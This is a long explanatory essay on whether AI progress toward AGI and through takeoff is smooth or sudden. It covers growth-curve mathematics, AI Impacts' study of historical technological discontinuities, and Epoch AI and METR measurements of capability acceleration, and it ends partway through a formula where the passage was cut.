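# Exponential or Sudden: The Shape of AI Progress and the Arrival of AGI

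## Kinds of growth curve and what counts as a jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about the shape of the path to AGI and through takeoff. Some expect a long run of systems that change little, then one that can do nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, made an influential case for this view in 2008. Others expect a smooth path, though possibly a very steep one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for that view in 2018.

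The dispute is hard to follow because people use the same few terms with different meanings. Two people who both predict a "hard takeoff" may have different events in mind, and someone who calls progress "exponential" may mean only that it is fast.

### Six curves from one starting point

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year, so that its doubling time stays fixed. Exponential growth can be slow. Money at 2 per cent interest takes 35 years to double. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself rises and the doublings come closer together. A hyperbolic curve is an extreme case that would reach infinity at a finite date if it continued. An S-shaped (or logistic) curve starts out close to exponential, passes an inflection point halfway up and flattens towards a ceiling. Step-like progress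 consists of long periods with little improvement, broken by sudden gains.

All six quantities below start at 1, and all except the step-like one double in the first year.

| Year | Linear | S-shaped (ceiling of 16) | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic | Step-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 | 1 |
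| 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9.3 | 16 | 52.5 | 65 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 32 | 210 | 909 | 16 |
| 6 | 7 | 13.9 | 64 | 945 | no finite value | 16 |

In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes a year, and each later one takes five-sixths as long as the one before. The sum 1 + 5/6 + 25/36 + … is 6, so infinitely many doublings take only six years. Growth in the super-exponential column also speeds up, from 100 per cent in the first year to 350 per cent in the sixth, but the value is finite at every date.

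David Roodman, who has modelled the long-run growth of the world economy, gives a compact way to write these differences in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Let y be the level of the quantity and g its growth rate. Then

g = s × y^B

where s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate stays at s whatever the level, and the curve is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, so each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. Any B above 0 produces infinity at a finite date; the hyperbolic column has a B of about 0.26. No real quantity gets to infinity, of course, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before its date arrives. It can still describe the years before that quite well. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* has a plain illustration, a speculative future in which world output doubles in 20 years, then in 10, 5, 2 and 1.

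Several of the columns are hard to tell apart for the first two or three years, and real measurements are noisy, so early data can fit both an exponential and an S-curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, interpreted its measurements of AI capability as exponential growth since 2019, and found that if an S-curve did fit them, its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the inflection point in the past.

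Progress in one technique can also follow an S-curve even if progress in the whole field does not. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, describes smooth progress as a series of S-curves that merge as people invent one component technology after another. Each component goes from useless to useful fairly abruptly and then levels off, while overall progress continues.

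### Measuring a jump in years

Calling progress "sudden" requires a way to measure how sudden it is. The research group AI Impacts collected cases of abrupt technological change as a guide to what AI might do. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the advance came.

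AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a linear example. A metric stands at 600 units and has been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

For an exponential trend the same reasoning works with logarithms:

size in years = (ln observed value − ln predicted value) ÷ yearly log growth

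The predicted value is the one the old trend would have reached by that date, so it already allows for the time since the last record. Suppose a metric doubles every year, so that its yearly log growth is ln 2, or about 0.693, and a new system scores a thousand times the predicted value. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.91, and dividing that by 0.693 gives just under 10, so the jump equals about ten years of progress at the old rate.

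The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the previous rate, depends heavily on how steep the trend already was. A thousandfold jump equals about a century of progress on a trend that doubles every ten years, but only about three years and four months on one that doubles every four months. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so in a fast-moving field, a gain that astonishes users might not count as even a moderate jump. The measure reflects how surprising a gain is relative to the trend and is a poor guide to how much the world changes.

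What counts as a jump also depends on which trend one extends. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, and favours exponential when in doubt. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early against an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, against a hyperbolic one. For this reason, AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for jumps that a researcher judges to be a clear departure from a well-established trend.

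The definition excludes catching up after a stall. If the step-like quantity in the table had been doubling yearly before year 0, its leap to 16 in year 4 would put it exactly back on trend, and the discontinuity would be zero. The definition also excludes the first item of a new kind. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress but uninteresting. If AGI arrives, the number of AGI systems will also go from zero to one on a particular day, but a broader measure, such as the share of paid work that AI can do, may or may not jump on the same day.

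### Speed, continuity and rate

How fast progress is and whether it is continuous are separate questions, because speed is the steepness of the curve and a discontinuity is a departure from it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes around three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. This could happen without a jump in any single month.

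Feedback is the usual reason to expect a curve like this. If AI speeds up AI research, each advance makes the next a little quicker. AI Impacts points out that such a loop is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to the people living through it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that very dangerous abilities could emerge before anyone has adequate safeguards, even without a discontinuous jump.

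When a trend breaks, either its level or its rate can change. Suppose a metric doubles every year. If it suddenly quadruples and then goes back to doubling yearly, it stays two years ahead of the old trend for good. If it instead starts doubling every six months, nobody will notice anything on the day of the change, but the metric will be two years ahead after two years and ten years ahead after ten, and the gap will keep widening. The rate change matters far more than the jump for forecasting a distant milestone. It is also harder to spot early, because one or two good results look the same in both cases. AI Impacts adopts a faster trend only after two surprising data points in a row.

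Writers define "discontinuity" differently. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts abrupt changes in the rate of progress as well as jumps in the level of capability. By that standard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes two discontinuities, even if capability never jumps. In his account, progress speeds up sharply when AI can do all the cognitive work a human can, and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. It is clearer to use "discontinuity" only for a jump in the level and to call a lasting change of slope a "rate change".

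Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the time span and the curve it is compared with. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly follows a single hyperbolic curve, and the industrial revolution is part of that trend. It would have looked like a break to someone who had fitted an exponential to the earlier millennia. Much of the disagreement over whether AI will be "discontinuous" is about which curve to treat as normal.

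### Jumps to AGI and jumps from it

Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) distinguishes two predictions that are often made together. Sudden emergence is a jump from AI of limited consequence to AGI. Explosive aftermath is very fast progress once AGI exists, however gradually it arrived. *Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online wiki Issawiki, calls these a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* AGI, and adds that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

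The sudden emergence of AGI and explosive progress afterward are separate predictions, and neither implies the other. A single missing insight could produce AGI suddenly, and the new system might then improve at an ordinary pace because it already uses most of the available chips. Or AGI could arrive in small steps, with each year's systems somewhat more useful than the last, and progress could become explosive only after AI had taken over the research. An argument that self-improving AI would advance very quickly is therefore evidence for explosive progress after AGI, but not for sudden emergence. Sudden emergence needs a separate argument, such as that self-improvement dies out below some threshold.

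Christiano expects a continuous takeoff, meaning that before there is incredibly powerful AI there will be "AI which is merely very powerful", with large effects of its own. He expects somewhat weaker AI to bring about something like 50 per cent growth in world output before AI can bring about 100 per cent growth, probably years before. Such a takeoff would still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the gap of years as Christiano's guess, not part of the definition, so a takeoff with a much shorter gap could still be continuous.

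Christiano has also offered a test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year period has to end before the single year begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy the test, because it would fall within a four-year period in which output at least doubled. A hyperbolic path with doubling times of 4, 2 and then 1 year counts as slow, but a path on which output grows at 3 per cent a year until the year AGI arrives and doubles in the next does not.

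Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree less about what happens after AI reaches human level than their reputations suggest. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which Christiano says safety researchers roughly agree that progress will be very quick by that point. He says they mainly disagree about what happens before then, and he thinks the world will already have changed a great deal.

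### Why the shape matters

The shape of AI progress most obviously affects how much warning people get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual path on which people have time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board. A sudden takeoff comes with little warning. But people get used to gradual change. If each year's systems are only a little stranger than the last, there may be no moment when anyone feels obliged to act.

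The shape also affects whether one company or country could pull far ahead of everyone else. Such a decisive advantage doesn't seem to require a large discontinuity, though AI Impacts suggests that it arguably does. Companies can plausibly keep a secret for six months. If capability doubles every year, a developer with a six-month lead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as capable, with no discontinuity.

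The shape of progress also affects whether developers can learn from weaker systems in time. When someone finds a way to talk a language model out of its safety rules, the developer can fix the flaw in the next version. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, argues that in a fast takeoff, developers might have to find all such flaws before release, because a system could become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready. A jump would cause a different problem, because tests on the systems before it might reveal little about the one after it.

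A gradual path would still carry risks. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer, because very capable AI would bring massive economic and probably social change long before it became superhuman. Many governments and companies would then be competing over powerful systems at once, and none of them could steer the outcome alone.

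## Whether past technologies improved smoothly or in steps

The computer chip is the standard example of smooth exponential progress. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed that the density of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Many people now quote 18 months. The choice matters a great deal, as *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James et al., 2012) points out. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months multiplies performance by about 100, while doubling every year multiplies it by more than 1,000. Moore's law may also have been partly self-fulfilling, because chip companies invested heavily to keep up with it.

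Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, built a much more general theory on the same pattern, the law of accelerating returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes its central idea as a "cascade of S-curves", in which a successor takes over as each technology levels off and the overall trend stays exponential. Kurzweil supported this in *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002) with a chart of "49 famous computing devices" from the previous century. The devices used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes. Kurzweil has also extended the law beyond computing, to a single curve that runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and human technology.

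The main objection to this evidence is that Kurzweil chose the points, and people remember recent events better than older ones. Someone listing the great turning points of history might think of about as many from the last 100 years as from the 900 years before that, and as many again from the 9,000 years before those. The gaps between events would then shrink towards the present, so change would seem to accelerate. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1500 would have found acceleration towards 1500 for the same reason.

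The objection is weaker against the computing chart, because calculations per second can be measured, unlike turning points. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite other long-run studies of computers that found faster-than-exponential improvement. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Still, famous machines are a selected sample, and even a perfect record in computing would not show that a successor always appears when a technology levels off. Testing that requires data on many technologies, including unremarkable ones.

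### Exponential trends outside computing

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, among them transistors, aluminium and beer. They used hindcasting. For each technology they pretended to stand at some past date, fitted a formula to the data up to then, forecast the later costs and compared the forecast with what happened. They tested six formulas this way. The two most important were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage a year, and Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936:

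Moore: cost = A × e^(−m × time)

Wright: cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

The letters A, B, m and w stand for constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Moore's law makes progress depend on time and Wright's law makes it depend on cumulative production, but their forecasts are similar because production tends to grow exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and cumulative production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 20 per cent every three years and both formulas describe the same curve. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one formula missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

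Smooth exponential progress over time may depend on exponentially growing effort. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict a slowdown and Moore's law would not, but few cases in the historical data could show which law is right.

Nagy and colleagues also found that information technology improves unusually fast, but its curve has the same shape as those of other technologies. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year over the period they had data for, while the cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent and that of American milk by about 2 per cent. Solar panels still went from the equivalent of about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013.

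Farmer and Lafond treated these trends as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the technology's average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling, and the noise is different each year. If an invention suddenly halves the cost in this model, the cost continues from the new, lower level at the old rate. A random walk can therefore contain jumps. Forecasts get worse with distance because the noise accumulates, and any error in estimating the drift adds to this. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error under the model is about nine times as large for a forecast 20 years ahead as for a forecast one year ahead.

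Once adjusted for noise that carries over from one year to the next, this single model described the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts well. Some technologies changed their rate of improvement abruptly, but these changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Among these were crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Their finding that technologies improve at a roughly steady percentage rate therefore applies only to those that do improve, and does not imply that any particular technology will. They also used average costs, which can hide a lot of sudden change in the products themselves.

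### The case for steps

The marketing study *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets and found long periods with no improvement, followed by sharp gains. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once and sometimes not at all. These findings differed from the standard view at the time, which was that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

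Sood and colleagues turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer storage, monitors and car batteries. They used 804 data points, each recording the best performance of any product on sale for one technology in one year, in units such as lumens per watt for lamps or bytes per square inch for storage.

The model has two linked parts, one for how big the next step will be and one for how long it will take to come:

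expected step = M × a × e^(effect of the wait before it and other factors)

expected wait = K × b × e^(effect of the last step and other factors)

M and K are the same for every technology, while a and b reflect whether a particular technology tends to have large steps and long waits. The model estimates a and b by combining the technology's own history with that of the others. The forecast for a brand-new technology relies entirely on the others, and its own history gets more weight with each step it takes. The other factors include the technology's year of introduction and the number of rivals in its market. To forecast performance, the model holds it flat for the expected wait, raises it by the expected step, and repeats.

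Sood and colleagues withheld each technology's last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and compared how well Step And Wait and eight other models predicted them. One was an exponential, representing both Moore's law and Kryder's law, a similar rule for hard disks. Three were S-curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz), and two others, Gupta and Tobit II, allowed irregular steps. The last two were a forecast of no change and a simple regression on yearly changes. The errors below are in natural logarithms, so 0.13 means being off by about 14 per cent and 0.30 by about 35 per cent.

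| Model | Median error without the other factors | Median error with them |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not tested |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | not tested | 0.55 |

Step And Wait was clearly the most accurate model on this measure. With the other factors included, its median error was less than half that of the next-best model, and it was best or joint best for 10 of the 25 technologies. On a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, it tied with the exponential and two of the S-curves at 7 per cent.

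The size of Step And Wait's lead also depends on using the median error. The mean of the 25 errors is about 0.41 for both Step And Wait and the logistic curve, and 0.42 for the exponential. Step And Wait had an error of zero for five technologies, including arc lamps and copper cable, but errors of about 1.4, or a factor of four, for several others, such as LED lighting and laser printers.

The good results of the "no change" forecast fit this pattern. For 12 of the 25 technologies, Step And Wait predicted an average wait of at least five years, which was the length of the whole test, so predicting no change was often accurate. Over 20 years, that forecast would have been very inaccurate. The test is therefore good evidence that a product's performance often stays flat for years, but much weaker evidence about the shape of progress over decades.

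Sood and colleagues also conclude that Moore's law does not generalise across markets. This seems to contradict the cost studies, partly because they define "Moore's law" differently. Sood and colleagues tested whether other technologies improve as fast as Moore's and Kryder's laws imply, and found that only fibre optics and wireless came close. Nagy and colleagues use "Moore's law" to mean constant percentage improvement at any speed, so even a slow exponential fits their definition.

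### The same staircase at two distances

The same progress can look like a series of steps over short periods and an exponential over long ones. Suppose a technology improves by 41 per cent every six months and does not change in between. Its performance almost doubles each year, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 1.99.

| Months | Staircase | Smooth doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 |
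| 6 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 120 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The staircase doubles exactly from one January to the next, even though monthly measurements show long flat stretches and sudden leaps. It is never more than six months behind the smooth curve, and each step only brings it back to the curve, so none of the steps is a discontinuity relative to the yearly trend.

In the Step And Wait model, hard disks improved in steps averaging about 42 per cent every 15 months. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW*, a blog post on data storage, notes that the plotted line is close to straight and that a smooth exponential would fit nearly as well. Incandescent bulbs are at the other extreme, with steps of about 12 per cent roughly 20 years apart.

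How smooth progress looks also depends on whether one measures performance or cost. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013) lists shop prices from a time when the largest hard disk, at 4 terabytes, cost about 6.7 cents per gigabyte and the 3-terabyte disk cost 4.3 cents. A new generation of disks typically costs more per byte than the previous one at first, then gets cheaper during its time on the market. The record for capacity therefore rises in steps, while the price of storage falls more gradually. This explains much of the difference between the marketing studies, which recorded the best product on sale, and the statistical studies, which recorded unit costs.

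A graph of records tends to look like a staircase, because a record stays flat until somebody beats it. This happens even if nothing is improving. If someone draws a random number from the same range every year for a century, they will set a new high about five times on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 5.2, counting the first draw), and the waits between new highs will tend to get longer. The rules that Sood and colleagues followed have the same effect, since they recorded the best commercial product and assumed no minor improvements between steps. A staircase in such data is therefore poor evidence that progress depends on rare breakthroughs.

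Even records can follow an exponential over long periods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) measures long-run progress by the record-breaking results across a whole field. It models the trend as a noisy exponential and treats S-curves in short stretches of the data as temporary. Steps too large for any reasonable average to smooth out are harder to explain this way.

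### Jumps of a century or more

AI Impacts searched for such steps. Its researchers collected possible discontinuities from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, to whom they offered a bounty. They then looked for a measurable trend related to each one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results. It gives the number of trends as 37 in its introduction and 38 in its summary, and the project's main page also gives 38.

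Ten events were both large (at least 100 years) and robust.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
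| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

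Several of these were jumps on a narrow measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, against an earlier record of about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city. It may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted it. Grace found that "product features", such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of any kind per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Engineers can often greatly improve one feature if they are willing to sacrifice the others.

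A technology's fame was a poor predictor of whether it had caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate jump. The only two AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### How often trends jump

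On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large robust discontinuity, but these jumps were so big that they supplied about 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. The figures depend on the method of averaging. The 0.1 per cent rate is the mean of the trends' individual rates. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, the rate fell to about 0.02 per cent, largely because a few trends cover thousands of years with poor data.

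Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large robust discontinuity. This share doesn't apply to technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its figures as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends, though it may have missed jumps in trends it examined only over short periods. The cost studies have the opposite bias, since Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies with a clear improving trend and enough yearly data.

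Nuño Sempere, who also investigated some of the shipping data, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind. Working mainly from each technology's Wikipedia article, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24 per cent of the list.

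This looks close to 32 per cent, but Sempere's "big" is a looser standard than "large and robust". Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet the stricter standard, which leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent. The sample is fairer, but the measurement is cruder because it relies on one person's impression instead of a calculation. Sempere can count cases for which no good figures exist, but a reader interested in discontinuities may also see too many. Judging by the two studies together, large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare.

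Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often happened together. Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Growth in the land speed record increased from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year at about the time jet-propelled cars arrived. The printing press did not cause a robust jump in the number of books, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

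Grace infers that a jump may be a warning of further fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. One reason for caution is that the study's method can count a change in growth rate alone as a large discontinuity. If a trend's yearly log growth rises from 0.01 to 0.2, with no jump in its level, and the next record comes ten years later, the log of the metric will have gained 2, when the old trend predicted 0.1. The excess of 1.9 equals 190 years of progress at the old rate. Where records are far apart, some overlap between measured discontinuities and rate changes is therefore almost guaranteed.

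### Flight, the bomb and the *Great Eastern*

The transatlantic flight of 1919 was a huge jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, although aircraft had been improving gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have beaten ships to that speed by only about six years. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles.

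For the next 16 years aircraft gained both speed and range, while liners still held every transatlantic record. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours in a modified bomber, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft speed had risen from 30 miles per hour to their average of about 120, or about 9 per cent a year. The transatlantic record rose by the whole amount in a single day, because aircraft only then had the range to make the crossing.

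Anyone tracking aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Once rockets were improving faster than planes, a forecaster could have predicted that the first rocket to cross an ocean would break the speed record by a wide margin.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a jump with no gradual trend of this kind behind it. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far larger energy inside the nucleus, which physicists had only recently learned to split. A chain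 reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a small prototype does not produce a small nuclear explosion.

Money also contributed. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a massive effort to build one. Grace lists these features as possible causes, but we can't tell from a single case which of them were necessary. Even this jump depends on the measure used. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

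Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, designed to carry passengers to the Far East, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend fitted to Royal Navy ships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fits those ships better. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in the late 1860s, only about that many years after the launch, so even an infinitely large ship could not have been much further ahead of it.

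The ship was nearly on trend, but it was not a success. Its cargo holds were never full, it ran at a loss for years, and its most useful work was laying the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The hyperbolic trend also stopped holding soon afterwards, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

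## What measurements of AI show about the shape of progress

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike the weight of a ship or the duration of a flight, so researchers have had to construct measures of it. The choice of measure affects the shape of the curve. Three measures have records long enough to show a trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one number. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. All three have improved since 2022, and the improvement has sped up in each, but at different dates and by very different amounts.

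### One scale from many tests

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and it does not stay useful for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then get almost everything right, and scores can hardly rise any further however much the models improve. The ECI gets round this by stitching dozens of benchmarks together. It assumes that scores on all of them follow the same type of S-curve:

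expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 30 points above it 95 per cent. Epoch estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit all the known results, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

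Only the gap between C and D matters, so Epoch could number the scale however it liked. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130.

The main event in the record was the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI found that record-setting reasoning models then gained about 14 points a year up to June 2026, in a nearly straight line. Non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

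Seen close up, the record is another staircase. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and the best score almost a year later was 126.5.

### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether this speed-up was real and whether it appeared in other data. It used four metrics, including the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon. The other two were indexes that Epoch built with the same kind of S-curve. One combined several mathematics benchmarks, from school competition problems to research-level ones, and the other used WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

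Epoch then fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, y is the metric, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | At most one change of slope, at whatever date fits best |
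| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A yearly gain that rises by a fixed amount |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A yearly gain that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | A yearly gain that rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinity at the date t₀ |

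A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with the later scores. Then it added one more model, refitted the curves and compared again, repeating this until no models were left. It had decided in advance to rely mainly on errors over the next six months, though it also calculated them for the next model alone and for 3, 9 and 12 months ahead.

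More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three large developers, the best score available on each day, and daily values interpolated between records. It also checked whether a different curve would fit best after removing single observations or blocks of a tenth of the daily data. The main conclusions held in every case.

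Three of the four metrics (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence for acceleration over a single straight line is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a sudden break over a smooth upward bend.

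Epoch also separated reasoning models from other models after it had seen the break. The curve describes what happened, but its success gives little reason to think anyone could have forecast the break in early 2024. The cause is somewhat unclear, because within the same few months developers began to do more reinforcement learning, use more computation for each answer and train models to write out their reasoning.

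On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. Alternatively, progress may have accelerated but the data were too thin to show it, because the WeirdML record has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

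The three accelerating metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning cheap to run. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### The length of task an AI can complete

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced a measure with a more tangible unit. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The AI itself may work much faster or slower. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fits a logistic curve to each AI's successes and failures. The curve amounts to this:

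chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

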